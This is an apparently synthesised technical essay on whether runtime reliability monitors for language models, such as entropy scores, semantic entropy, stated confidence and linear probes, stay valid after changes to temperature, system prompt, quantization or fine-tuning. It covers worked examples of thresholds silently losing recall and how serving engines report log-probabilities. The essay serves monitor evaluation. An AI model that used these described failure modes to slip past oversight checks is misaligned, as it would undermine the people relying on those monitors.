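# Do runtime monitors of language-model reliability survive changes in decoding, prompting and fine-tuning?

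## What reliability monitors read and what can change beneath them

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and it writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones. A runtime reliability monitor scores each answer while the model runs and flags those whose score reaches a threshold, so that other software can withhold them, search for evidence or pass them to a person. Some monitors compute the score from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in its answer. Others compare several attempts at the same question, prompt the model to state its confidence, or use values computed inside the network. In every case, someone picks the threshold using answers from one particular setup of the model.

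Suppose a team runs a question-answering assistant for hospital pharmacists. In spring the team collects a thousand questions with known answers, runs the model on them, scores every response and sets the monitor's threshold so that it flags 5% of the correct answers. Over the next months the team changes the assistant but leaves the monitor as it was. It lowers the temperature, a setting that controls how random the wording is, to make replies more consistent. It adds a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers, and moves to a 4-bit copy of the model to save memory. In autumn it installs a version with further training on the hospital's own documents.

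Each of these steps changed the model's configuration, meaning the weights, numerical precision, decoding settings (such as temperature) and system prompt that determine how it produces an answer. Whether a flag in autumn indicates the same thing as it did in spring depends on the step and on what the monitor computes. It also depends on how the monitor is used, because a score can still rank answers well when its threshold is no longer useful.

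### The scores

The cheapest score is a by-product of generation. At every step the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the log-probability of a whole answer s to a prompt x is a sum over the answer's tokens, as in Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*:

log P(s | x) = Σᵢ log P(sᵢ | s₁…sᵢ₋₁, x)

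Each additional token lowers an answer's joint probability, regardless of the answer's quality. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, while forty such tokens have 0.015. Many monitors therefore divide the sum of the token log-probabilities by the number of tokens, N. Farquhar and colleagues do this too, but concede that it has "little theoretical justification in the literature".

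This score uses only the tokens that the model emitted. Mean token entropy, which *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software library for uncertainty estimation, includes among its methods, also takes in the alternatives:

(1/N) Σᵢ Hᵢ, where Hᵢ = −Σᵥ P(v | s₁…sᵢ₋₁, x) log P(v | s₁…sᵢ₋₁, x)

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Hᵢ is zero when one token has all the probability, and 0.69 nats (the unit for entropy computed with natural logarithms) when two tokens each have a probability of one half.

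When the model hesitates between two phrasings of the same fact, the log-probability of its answer falls and the token entropy rises. Both then point to a doubtful answer, though a choice of wording is no reason to distrust the fact. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a remedy, semantic entropy, which measures the spread over meanings. The monitor samples several answers to the same question and puts two answers in one group when each entails the other (a second language model can judge this). It then adds up the probability in each group c and takes the entropy of the result:

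SE(x) = −Σ_c P(c | x) log P(c | x)

In a simpler, discrete version, P(c | x) is the share of samples in group c, so the monitor needs no token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version works about as well as the one that uses them.

One of their example questions asks what the drug sotorasib targets. Suppose six of ten samples name the protein variant KRAS G12C (the right answer), three name G12D and one names something else. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230, or about 0.90 nats. Ten samples with ten different meanings would give ln 10, about 2.30 nats. Ten samples with the same meaning would give zero, even if the answer were false. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claim to "confabulations", wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next.

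Stated confidence is simpler still, since the prompt asks the model to write a number c between 0 and 100 next to its answer, and the uncertainty score is 1 − c/100. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compares this score with token probabilities and with a score from a separate model that grades hedging words such as "probably". The paper leaves out semantic entropy, partly because it takes more computation and partly because it describes the question more than the answer. If two pharmacists asked the same question about sotorasib and got different replies, the semantic entropy would be the same for both, but the replies' log-probabilities would differ.

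A linear probe bypasses the output. As the model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long vector of numbers, the hidden state or activation h, and the probe computes

score = w · h + b

where a training procedure has chosen the weights w and the offset b to separate examples that carry the labels "right" and "wrong". Passing the score through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns it into a probability. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, attached such a probe about 95% of the way up the network and had it score each token as the model wrote it. On long answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model the probe separated invented names, dates and citations from genuine ones better than a long-form version of semantic entropy did (0.87 against 0.71 on the AUROC scale, on which 0.5 is chance),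 and at almost no extra computing cost. The price is that w belongs to one model's internal coordinates.

Not every operator can build all of these monitors. A probe needs access to activations, which most commercial interfaces don't provide, and token probabilities are sometimes unavailable too. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reported an error message that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", though GPT-5.1 still returned some. Operators without activations or token probabilities can still use the discrete form of semantic entropy and stated confidence.

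### The four changes

**Temperature** acts at the very end of the computation. The last layer gives every token v a number zᵥ, and the model draws the next token with probability

P(v) = exp(zᵥ/T) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ/T)

so that a temperature T below 1 concentrates the draw on the likeliest tokens. The weights stay the same, and so do the activations for any fixed text. A probe that reads the last token of the prompt therefore returns an identical score at every temperature, while one that reads the answer's tokens may meet a different answer. For log-probabilities the effect depends on the serving software. In vLLM, a widely used program for running models, version V1 computes them before temperature scaling, according to a reply in the forum thread *Given a completion text for a fixed prompt text*, so a given text keeps its score whatever T is. Semantic entropy is the most exposed, provided that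 its samples come at the served temperature. If each of the three sotorasib answers were a single token, halving T from 1 to 0.5 would square the probabilities and rescale them, from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the entropy would fall from 0.90 to 0.59 nats. A threshold at 0.7 catches the question before the change and misses it afterwards, though the model knows exactly as much about sotorasib as it did.

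The team can avoid this by fixing a separate sampling temperature for the monitor. Farquhar and colleagues drew their ten samples at temperature 1 and judged a separate answer drawn at 0.1. Some hosted models also don't let customers change the temperature. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic tells callers to omit the setting, and some values return an error.

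**A system prompt** is text that the operator places before the user's message. It changes x in every formula above but not the weights. Through the attention mechanism, which lets each token's activation draw on all earlier tokens, it can also alter every hidden state that follows it, so it can affect every monitor. An instruction to keep answers short changes the sum in the log-probability, and an instruction to sound decisive may raise the stated confidence without improving the answers. The prompt can also affect probes. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied how much reasoning the prompt asked for. Accuracy did not fall, but probes on two models generally separated right from wrong answers least well when the prompt asked for a brief explanation.

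**Quantization** stores or computes the model's numbers with fewer bits. In the simplest scheme, each weight w becomes Δ · round(w/Δ) for some step size Δ, and 4 bits allow only 16 values. Each weight moves by at most half a step, but the errors pass through all the layers and shift both token probabilities and activations somewhat, so quantization can affect any monitor. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) covered two standard formats, 8-bit INT8 and 4-bit NF4; GPTQ and AWQ, which compress only the weights; and W8A8, which keeps both weights and activations at 8 bits.

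Small numerical differences are common even without quantization, and they need not matter. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, ran one unchanged model on two types of graphics processor and got bit-identical activations at only one of the 17 layers they checked. Their probe's false-alarm rate barely changed, and the ratio of the rates on the two processors stayed between 0.9995 and 1.0029.

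**Fine-tuning** is further training on new examples. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. LoRA, the common cheap method, freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds on:

W′ = W + (α/r) B A

The rank r is small, and α is a scaling constant. For a 4096-by-4096 matrix with r = 16, the two thin matrices together hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. QLoRA trains the same kind of addition to a model whose weights are already stored in 4 bits. An operator can keep BA separate at run time or merge it into W, and both give the same result apart from rounding.

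Fine-tuning can have large downstream effects even when it trains few values, because those values, unlike rounding errors, are optimised to change behaviour. If fine-tuning moves a hidden state from h to h + d, a frozen probe (one that keeps its old w, b and threshold) returns its old score plus w · d. This extra term shifts all scores equally if it is the same for every input, but can change their ranking if it varies. Duan's frozen probes lost a median of 0.002 of AUROC under INT8 and NF4, 0.037 under LoRA and 0.057 under QLoRA, and *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast between quantization and fine-tuning. Both studies used safety probes, which detect things like harmful requests or personal data, so the figures show how far activations move, but indicate only by analogy what a probe for wrong answers would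 lose. Fine-tuning also affects output-based scores, since it changes the token probabilities, the variety of the samples and often how much the model hedges.

In practice, these changes can happen together. Of the 18 pairs of public model versions that Shire and Kim listed, seven also differed in settings such as the maximum input length. Llama 3.1 added a default block of system text that Llama 3 lacked, and Qwen2.5 reworded the default system text in Qwen2. According to Anthropic's guide, a request that does not specify "effort", the setting for how deeply the model thinks, runs one level higher on Claude Fable 5.2 than on Claude Opus 5.5, without returning an error. An operator who means to change only the model's name may therefore change its decoding too.

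### What it means for a monitor to survive

If the pharmacists' team reruns its thousand questions in autumn, it could check whether wrong answers still tend to get higher uncertainty scores than right ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1. Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy over the raw wording, across 30 combinations of model and task. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change if a constant is added to all of them, or if they are all positive and are squared.

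The team could instead check calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the answers that carry a confidence of 0.8, about 80% should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |accuracy in bin m − mean confidence in bin m|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n the total. Say 60 answers have a mean confidence of 0.9 and 48 of them are right, while 40 have a mean confidence of 0.6 and 24 are right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the ECE is 0.06. A monitor can have one virtue and lack the other. One that reports a confidence of 0.7 for every answer, on questions that the model gets right 70% of the time, has a perfect ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Log-probabilities summed over an answer and entropies are not probabilities of being right,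 so calibration applies to them only after somebody has fitted a mapping from score to probability, and that mapping can go out of date like anything else fitted to the old configuration.

Neither check covers what the team set up in spring, which was a threshold. The operating point is the pair of rates that a monitor has at its chosen threshold: the false-positive rate, here the share of right answers it flags, and the true-positive rate or recall, the share of wrong answers it flags. (Some writers call a monitor "calibrated" when its threshold gives the intended false-positive rate. Shire and Kim do, and they take care to say that they do not mean calibrated probabilities.)

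An update can change how many answers a monitor flags at a fixed threshold without changing how well its scores rank them. Suppose the scores of right answers are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and those of wrong answers follow the same distribution shifted two units higher. The AUROC is then 0.92, and a threshold that flags 1% of right answers catches 37% of wrong ones. If an update raises every score by one unit, the AUROC is unchanged, but the old threshold now flags 9% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones.

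Shire and Kim measured a similar effect in a real update. They fitted a probe for harmful prompts to the base version of Mistral-7B, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied both unchanged to the instruction-tuned version. The false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, the largest rise in their main set of tests, and the true-positive rate rose from about 40% to 79%. AUROC, which measures only ranking, slipped from 0.917 to 0.911, so someone tracking it alone would have left the monitor unchanged while reviewers had fifteen times as many false alarms to clear. This monitor was again a safety probe, but a probe for any other property could also keep its ranking while its false-positive rate at a fixed threshold changes.

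Uncertainty scores for wrong answers have a threshold problem of their own, and it shows up even when the model stays fixed. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, set thresholds on one collection of questions, used them on another, and averaged the absolute gap between the recall they had aimed for and the recall they got. For a score that asks Llama-3-8B whether its own answer is true, the average gap was 0.035 when both collections were trivia questions and 0.255 when the thresholds came from mathematics problems. Semantic entropy held up better, going from 0.035 to 0.073. (Conformal prediction, which picks a threshold so as to guarantee an error rate, also relies on the old data resembling the new.)

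Bakman and colleagues point out that most research on uncertainty scores reports only threshold-free measures such as AUROC. Comparisons across configurations also tend to recompute everything for each one. Tao and colleagues computed AUROC and ECE separately for each of 80 models, including quantized variants. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, drew new samples and computed new scores before and after fine-tuning. In one of their cases, a small Llama model answering questions taken from web searches, LoRA raised the AUROC of a score based on sequence probability from 0.698 to 0.762. This suggests the score is still worth computing, but does not show how the old threshold would perform. That threshold might now flag 20% of right answers or hardly any, because all the scores may have shifted together while their order improved. Similarly, training a new probe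 on each version of a model shows whether the information is still in the activations, but not whether the old w can still detect it.

Duan's design falls in between. Duan keeps the probe frozen but reports AUROC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate, and fixing that rate amounts to picking a new threshold after every update. To learn what happens to the old threshold, one has to freeze it along with the probe, run the new configuration and count the flags, as Shire and Kim did.

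The autumn check is harder for the pharmacists' team than it would be for a safety researcher, because the team has to grade the answers again. The fine-tuned model will get some questions right that its predecessor got wrong, and get others wrong that its predecessor got right. A safety researcher can keep the same labels after an update, because whether a prompt is harmful doesn't depend on the model. Suppose that the share of wrong answers falls from 20% to 10%, and that the monitor's operating point stays at exactly 5% false positives and 50% recall. For every thousand questions, the monitor flagged 100 wrong answers and 40 right ones in spring, and it flags 50 wrong answers and 45 right ones in autumn. The share of flags that are correct falls from 71% to 53%, even though the monitor's false positive rate and recall are unchanged.

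## What dataset-shift theory predicts

Predictors often have to work on data unlike their training data. Dataset-shift theory classifies the ways the two can differ and describes, for each, which old measurements still hold and what corrections are possible. Most of the theory deals with changes in the world, such as a disease outbreak that changes the X-rays a hospital's classifier receives. The pharmacists' team kept the same questions but changed its model, so the theory applies only in part.

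### Scores and errors under one configuration

Draw a question X from a fixed pool and run the model in configuration c. The model gives an answer A_c, the monitor computes a score S_c, and the error indicator E_c is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The monitor's performance under c depends only on the joint distribution of S_c and E_c. That distribution has three parts: the error rate r_c = P(E_c = 1), the distribution of scores among right answers, and the distribution of scores among wrong ones. At a threshold t,

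FPR_c(t) = P(S_c ≥ t | E_c = 0)

TPR_c(t) = P(S_c ≥ t | E_c = 1)

precision_c(t) = r_c · TPR_c(t) / (r_c · TPR_c(t) + (1 − r_c) · FPR_c(t))

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. AUROC compares the two score distributions with each other, so it does not depend on t or r_c. Calibration concerns the probability of error at a given score, P(E_c = 1 | S_c = s), which can change when any of the three parts changes.

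Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) give the closest formal account in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*. They use the term "inference-time model shift" for cases where a new temperature or numerical precision changes the distribution of scores but not the questions or the correct answers. They study conformal prediction, whose guarantee requires old and new scores to be exchangeable. Their tasks are multiple-choice and classification, and their label is the correct option, which no setting of the model can change.

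A reliability monitor's target, whether the model picked the correct option, is less stable because it can change with the model. That is why the pharmacists' team had to grade the answers again and why E has the subscript c as well.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) studies covariate shift, in which the distribution of a predictor's inputs x changes from p(x) to q(x), while the distribution of labels y for a given input, p(y | x), stays the same. Amos Storkey's opening chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with a smoking ban, which changes people's smoking habits but not the risk of lung cancer for a given habit.

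Label shift is the reverse case, in which p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) give the example of a pneumonia outbreak, which makes the disease more common without changing how it looks on an X-ray. A fixed classifier therefore keeps its true-positive and false-positive rates. But a patient with a given X-ray is now more likely to have pneumonia, so the classifier's probabilities are too low.

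Concept shift is a change in p(y | x) itself, so that the same input calls for a different prediction. (Usage varies, and Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, tried to reconcile it.)

Which kind of shift a configuration change causes depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the question alone, the change leaves p(x) the same but alters the chance that the model gets a given question wrong. Changing the temperature, system prompt or quantization, or fine-tuning the model, then counts as concept shift, and no measurement made in spring can be relied on afterwards.

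The outlook is more hopeful if we treat the question and its answer together as the input. "KRAS G12C" is the right answer to the question about sotorasib whichever model wrote it, so the label of a given question-answer pair is fixed and only the frequency of the pairs changes, which is covariate shift. This describes a change in temperature well, provided that the monitor gives a fixed text a fixed score, as a probe does. The other three changes also alter how often each answer appears, but they can change the score of a given pair too, and classical covariate shift does not cover inputs that the new model recomputes.

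Another of Storkey's categories, "domain shift", covers the recomputed score. In domain shift, an unobserved quantity x₀ determines the label, the predictor receives x = f(x₀), and the measuring process f changes, as when a camera moves from a bright room to a dark one. For a monitor, x₀ would be the question and answer, and f would be the network with the monitor on top. Storkey suggests estimating the change in f by matching distributions, much as software corrects the brightness of one photograph to match another of a similar scene. Unlike a new camera, which leaves the scene unchanged, fine-tuning also changes which answers are wrong, so the analogy does not hold for the labels.

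An operator who has only a log of scores has to treat the score itself as the input. Label shift then means that r_c changes while both score distributions stay the same, as happened when the pharmacists' error rate halved and their monitor kept its 5% false-positive rate and 50% recall. Real updates are unlikely to fit this pattern, because they don't correct errors at random. Suppose the model got 200 of 1,000 questions wrong in spring and the monitor flagged 100 of those answers. Fine-tuning then corrects 80 of the flagged answers and 20 of the others, perhaps because the model learns most easily what it was already unsure about. The monitor catches only 20 of the 100 remaining errors, so recall falls from 50% to 20% even though the scores of those errors haven't changed. If the corrected answers now score like other right answers, precision is 31%, compared with 53% under pure label shift.

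### What importance weighting can correct

The standard correction for covariate shift gives each old example a weight equal to the ratio of the new density to the old:

E_q[g(x, y)] = E_p[(q(x)/p(x)) · g(x, y)]

Here g can be any quantity, for instance 1 for a flagged right answer and 0 otherwise. The formula requires p(y | x) to be the same before and after the shift. It also requires p(x) to be positive wherever q(x) is, since weighting can't make up for examples missing from the old data. Finally, the ratio q(x)/p(x) has to be known or estimated. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007), in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, treat estimating it accurately as one of the key tasks in the field, and call it naive to estimate the two densities separately first.

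Shimodaira used the weights to train a model rather than to evaluate one. The weights help when the model is too simple to express the true relation, because they make it fit best where the new data lie. Storkey doubts that covariate shift requires anything new in principle. If the model of p(y | x) is right, a change in p(x) does not affect its predictions, and the benefit of weighting is that a simpler model can suffice. A linear probe is a very simple model, so weighting might well improve one when the mix of questions changes.

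When the configuration changes but the pool of questions stays fixed, the weights on the questions are all 1 and correct nothing. Weights on the answers are more useful, and they can be calculated from the language model's probabilities, because each weight is the new probability of an answer divided by its old one. In the sotorasib example, with one token per answer, halving the temperature from 1 moved the probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The weights are therefore 1.30, 0.65 and 0.22. If the team has graded a thousand samples drawn at temperature 1, of which 600 are right, the weighted count is about 783 right and 217 wrong. The team learns that the error rate on this question falls from 40% to 22% without grading any new answers. It could do the same after quantization or fine-tuning if it also ran the new model over the old answers to get their new probabilities.

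This works for short answers. In long ones, the ratios for each token multiply. A ratio of 1.05 on each of 200 tokens gives about 17,000, so a few answers can dominate the average. The method also fails when the old configuration never produced the answers that matter. It can handle a change from temperature 1 to 0.5, but not from greedy decoding (always taking the most likely token) to temperature 1. A new line in the system prompt causes the same problem if the prompt counts as part of the input, because no spring input contained that line.

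Under label shift the weights are q(y)/p(y), and Lipton and colleagues showed how to estimate them without new labels. For a monitor that either flags an answer or doesn't, their method reduces to

r_new = (new flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

with both rates taken from the old labelled data. It needs TPR and FPR to differ, and it needs both to have survived the change. In the tidy version of the pharmacists' autumn the monitor flags 95 answers in a thousand, and (0.095 − 0.05)/(0.50 − 0.05) gives an error rate of exactly 10%.

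### A fixed threshold under moving scores

This example again uses two normal distributions of scores with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 for right answers and at 2 for wrong ones, with 10% of answers wrong. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of the right answers. An update could then add 0.5 to every score, subtract 0.5 from every score, or add independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score.

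| Change to the scores | AUROC | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | Precision | True-positive rate after resetting the threshold to 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 5.0% | 64% | 59% | 64% |
| Add 0.5 | 0.92 | 12.6% | 80% | 41% | 64% |
| Subtract 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.6% | 44% | 75% | 64% |
| Add noise | 0.84 | 12.2% | 60% | 35% | 41% |

Adding 0.5 makes the monitor catch more errors but also raises many more false alarms. Subtracting 0.5 is easier to overlook because precision rises and reviewers have less to do, so the update may look like an improvement even though the monitor misses over half the wrong answers. The scores also become miscalibrated. An answer that scored exactly 1.645 had a 29% chance of being wrong before the update, but only a 13% chance after 0.5 is added.

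The false-positive rate rises proportionally more at strict thresholds. Adding 0.5 to the scores multiplies the rate by 3.4 at a threshold set for 1% false positives, and by 2.5 at one set for 5%.

The noise raises the false-positive rate by almost as much as the constant does, so the two can't be distinguished by that rate alone. A new threshold completely corrects for the constant, but with the noise it restores the false-positive rate and leaves recall at 41%. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, ran a similar comparison on constructed scores. Adding the same constant to every score (translation) left AUROC unchanged but lowered accuracy at the fixed threshold from 0.735 to 0.550. Weakening the signal relative to the noise (attenuation) lowered AUROC by up to 0.13. Resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large translation, but only 17% to 37%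 of the accuracy lost to attenuation. To distinguish the two, Varshney recommends regressing new scores on old ones for the same inputs. The points lie on a line of slope 1 under pure translation, while noise scatters them.

Real updates can also change the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim compared a model that only shifts the scores of harmless prompts by a constant with one that also rescales their standard deviation. They compared the two on 120 combinations of update, dataset and layer in which the false-positive rate of their safety probes had changed by more than a factor of 1.5. The shift alone accounted for the change to within that factor in 32 combinations, and the shift with rescaling did so in 103. The second model used the mean and spread of the scores after the update, so it explains the change but could not have predicted it.

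The flag rate on unlabelled traffic is a poor guide to what has changed. After the addition of 0.5, the monitor flags 19.4% of all answers. Someone who assumed label shift and used the old rates would calculate that (0.194 − 0.05)/(0.64 − 0.05), or 24%, of answers are now wrong, when the figure is still 10%. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) reports the same problem for probes that judge whether a video-language model has seen enough evidence to answer. On an outside benchmark, their accuracy was 14% with the old threshold and 87% with one chosen on the new data. The label-shift method cannot repair this, because it starts from the flag rate at the old threshold. Temperature scaling, a calibration method unrelated to decoding temperature, cannot repair it either, because it divides every score by one constant and leaves accuracy at a fixed threshold unchanged.

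Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study of probes that predict a vision-language model's errors, which shows that no mapping computed from unlabelled scores alone can be calibrated after every update. Two updates can produce the same overall distribution of scores with different answers being wrong, and unlabelled scores can't distinguish between them. The study also found that further training mostly shifted the scores by a constant, which preserved their ranking but changed their calibration.

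*Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) found a similar pattern in probes that predict whether a model will solve a problem. Probes trained on English still ranked problems in other languages usefully, but the same predicted probability corresponded to different success rates in different languages. The study changed the questions and kept the model fixed, so its result supports the general pattern but doesn't test any of the four changes.

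### How temperature can reorder the scores

Unlike a constant, temperature can change the order of the scores. Suppose the model answers each of two questions with a single token, and the monitor's score is the entropy of the distribution from which the model samples. On the first question, two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each. On the second, one token has a probability of 0.8 and twenty others have 0.01 each.

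At temperature 1, the tie has an entropy of 0.69 nats and the long-tailed question has 1.10, so the long-tailed question looks more doubtful. At temperature 0.5, the tie still has 0.69 nats, because tied tokens stay tied at every temperature, but the leading token on the long-tailed question rises to a probability of 0.997 and the entropy falls to 0.03. The two entropies cross at a temperature of about 0.87, so lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.8 is enough to reverse their order. If a monitor compared ten samples on the long-tailed question, all ten would agree 11% of the time at temperature 1 and 97% of the time at 0.5.

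The reversal can help or harm, depending on how often the model is wrong on each question, which can also change with temperature. Suppose one of the tied tokens is right, so the model gets the first question wrong half the time at any temperature. If the leading token on the second question is also right, sampled answers to it are wrong 20% of the time at temperature 1 and 0.3% of the time at 0.5. The model is wrong less often on the second question at both temperatures, so lowering the temperature corrects the monitor's ranking. If the right answer is instead one of the twenty unlikely tokens, the model is almost always wrong on the second question at either temperature, but at 0.5 the monitor reports almost no uncertainty about it.

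When each question has only two possible answers, changing the temperature preserves the order of the questions by confidence, because a temperature of T raises the odds between the two answers to the power 1/T. Only the threshold needs adjusting. Reordering comes from differences in the shape of the distributions, which are common among open-ended questions.

Changing the temperature also disturbs calibration. If a model's most likely answer has a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1 and is right on 80% of such questions, the model's confidence is well calibrated. At temperature 0.5, the same answer has a probability of 0.997 but is still right only 80% of the time.

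### Translation and rotation of activations

If an update moves every activation by the same vector d, the scores of a linear probe with weights w all shift by w · d. This translation doesn't change their ranking, so only the threshold may need to change. An activation with thousands of coordinates can move far at right angles to w without changing its score.

Conversely, a large shift can still do damage even if it is nearly at right angles to w. In one of Shire and Kim's tests, 25 steps of fine-tuning on safety data moved the average activation of harmless prompts by 51 units, where one unit is a standard deviation of a coordinate. The cosine between this movement and w was only 0.04, but the average still moved about 2 units along w, and the safety probe's true-positive rate at its old threshold rose by 27 percentage points.

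Rotation is more dangerous. Picture the activations of right and wrong answers as two round clouds whose centres lie d′ standard deviations apart, with the probe's w pointing from one centre to the other. If an update turns the line between the centres by an angle θ, the probe registers only a share cos θ of the separation. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, derives the formulas that give

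AUROC = Φ(d′ · cos θ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With d′ = 2, AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.89 at 30 degrees, to 0.76 at 60 and to 0.5 at 90. Beyond 90 degrees wrong answers score lower than right ones. If the right answers keep their old scores, a rotation of 60 degrees leaves the false-positive rate at 5% and cuts recall from 64% to 26%, so a team that only counted false alarms would notice nothing.

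Tsatsos also measured such rotations, using probes for harmful requests. Further training of four base models into chat or reasoning models rotated the direction between safe and unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, while the frozen probes' AUROC on the main test set changed by −0.011 to +0.027. For the reasoning models, the formula predicted that the probes would keep 82% to 86% of the available separation, but they kept 88% to 98%. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was in directions that the probe does not register. Safe and unsafe prompts were also slightly easier to separate in the further-trained models, which would offset some of the loss. The angle is therefore a poor predictor of how much a probe will lose, at least at these sizes.

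Quantization seems to rotate directions less. Varshney compared the direction associated with refusals in a small Qwen model before and after simulated quantization. The cosine was 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.965, or about 15 degrees, at 4 bits. Within the 4-bit model, estimates from separate halves of the data had a cosine of only 0.980, so some of the apparent rotation could be sampling error, though Varshney's test found more rotation than sampling error would produce. If all 15 degrees were real, they would lower an AUROC of 0.921 to 0.914. This small loss of 0.007 is close to the median losses of 0.002 to 0.006 in Duan's quantization tests of safety probes.

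Both sets of measurements come from safety monitors, whose labels do not change when the model changes. For a probe that detects wrong answers, an update moves the clouds and also changes which answers belong to each. The frozen probe will keep flagging a corrected answer unless that answer moves from one cloud to the other.

### Predictions for the experiments

The theory predicts the kind of failure better than its size. Doula and Mühlhäuser concede that they have no way to forecast which change of configuration will do serious damage and which will do little. Still, several predictions are definite enough to fail:

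- A change of temperature alone leaves the score of a probe on the prompt's last token exactly as it was. Entropy at the served temperature falls as the temperature falls, so an old threshold flags fewer answers. Its AUROC can move in either direction, and should move most on open-ended questions.
- Quantization to 8 bits barely affects ranking, and 4 bits costs a probe about 0.01 of AUROC or less. Larger losses would mean that the errors of rounding depend strongly on the input, or that the model's answers have changed.
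- A new system prompt can move scores without any change in accuracy, since it can alter wording, length and stated confidence by itself. The theory gives no direction for the movement, and old data cannot supply one if they contain no example of the prompt.
- After fine-tuning, thresholds and calibration fail sooner than AUROC does, and strict thresholds fail worst. A new threshold restores the false-positive rate in every case, but restores recall only if the scores have mostly translated.
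- An update that makes the model more accurate can lower the monitor's recall, if it mainly corrects errors that the monitor used to catch. To see this, an experiment has to grade the new model's answers afresh.

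## Experiments that vary temperature, decoding method and numerical precision

### Which probabilities the server returns

Serving programs differ in how they compute the log-probabilities they report, and this can spoil the data from a temperature experiment. Before drawing a token, the server divides the logits, which are the last layer's raw outputs, by the temperature, and it may also apply penalties and cut-offs. It can report the token's log-probability from before or after these steps.

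The V1 engine of vLLM reports raw log-probabilities by default. The `--logprobs-mode` setting can switch it to values that include temperature and the top-k and top-p cut-offs, which restrict sampling to the most likely tokens. According to a comment in the vLLM source code, the older V0 engine used different values, so upgrading the engine could have changed every score even if the model stayed the same. The server of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, has also returned pre-sampling probabilities by default since the code change *server : fix logprobs, make it OAI-compatible (#10783)*, which added an option to return post-sampling probabilities instead. SGLang has the opposite default, because its switch for pre-temperature log-probabilities is off by default, according to its *Environment Variables*.

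The difference is large at low temperatures. For example, suppose a one-token answer to the sotorasib question has a raw probability of 0.6, and the two alternatives have 0.3 and 0.1. The answer's log-probability is −0.51 at every temperature with vLLM's default, but with SGLang's default it is −0.51 at temperature 1, −0.25 at 0.5 and −0.001 at 0.1. If the pharmacists' team lowered the temperature to 0.1 on SGLang, nearly every answer would look certain, and a threshold set at temperature 1 would flag almost nothing. Switching engines would also shift the scores, even if the temperature stayed at 0.5. A test at temperature 1 without penalties or cut-offs would miss the problem, because both defaults give the same log-probabilities under those settings.

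Commercial interfaces are harder to inspect. The blogger kinianlo notes that OpenAI's interface returns log-probabilities from before it applies logit bias, a caller's adjustment to particular tokens, but this does not show whether they also come from before temperature scaling. A caller can check by requesting a single token for the same prompt at two temperatures. The first token's unscaled distribution depends only on the prompt, so if the log-probabilities agree apart from rounding, the interface returns them without temperature scaling.

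The Chat Completions API can return an empty logprobs field even when the caller asks for it, according to a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response*. A monitor that treats an empty field as zero uncertainty would pass those answers unchecked.

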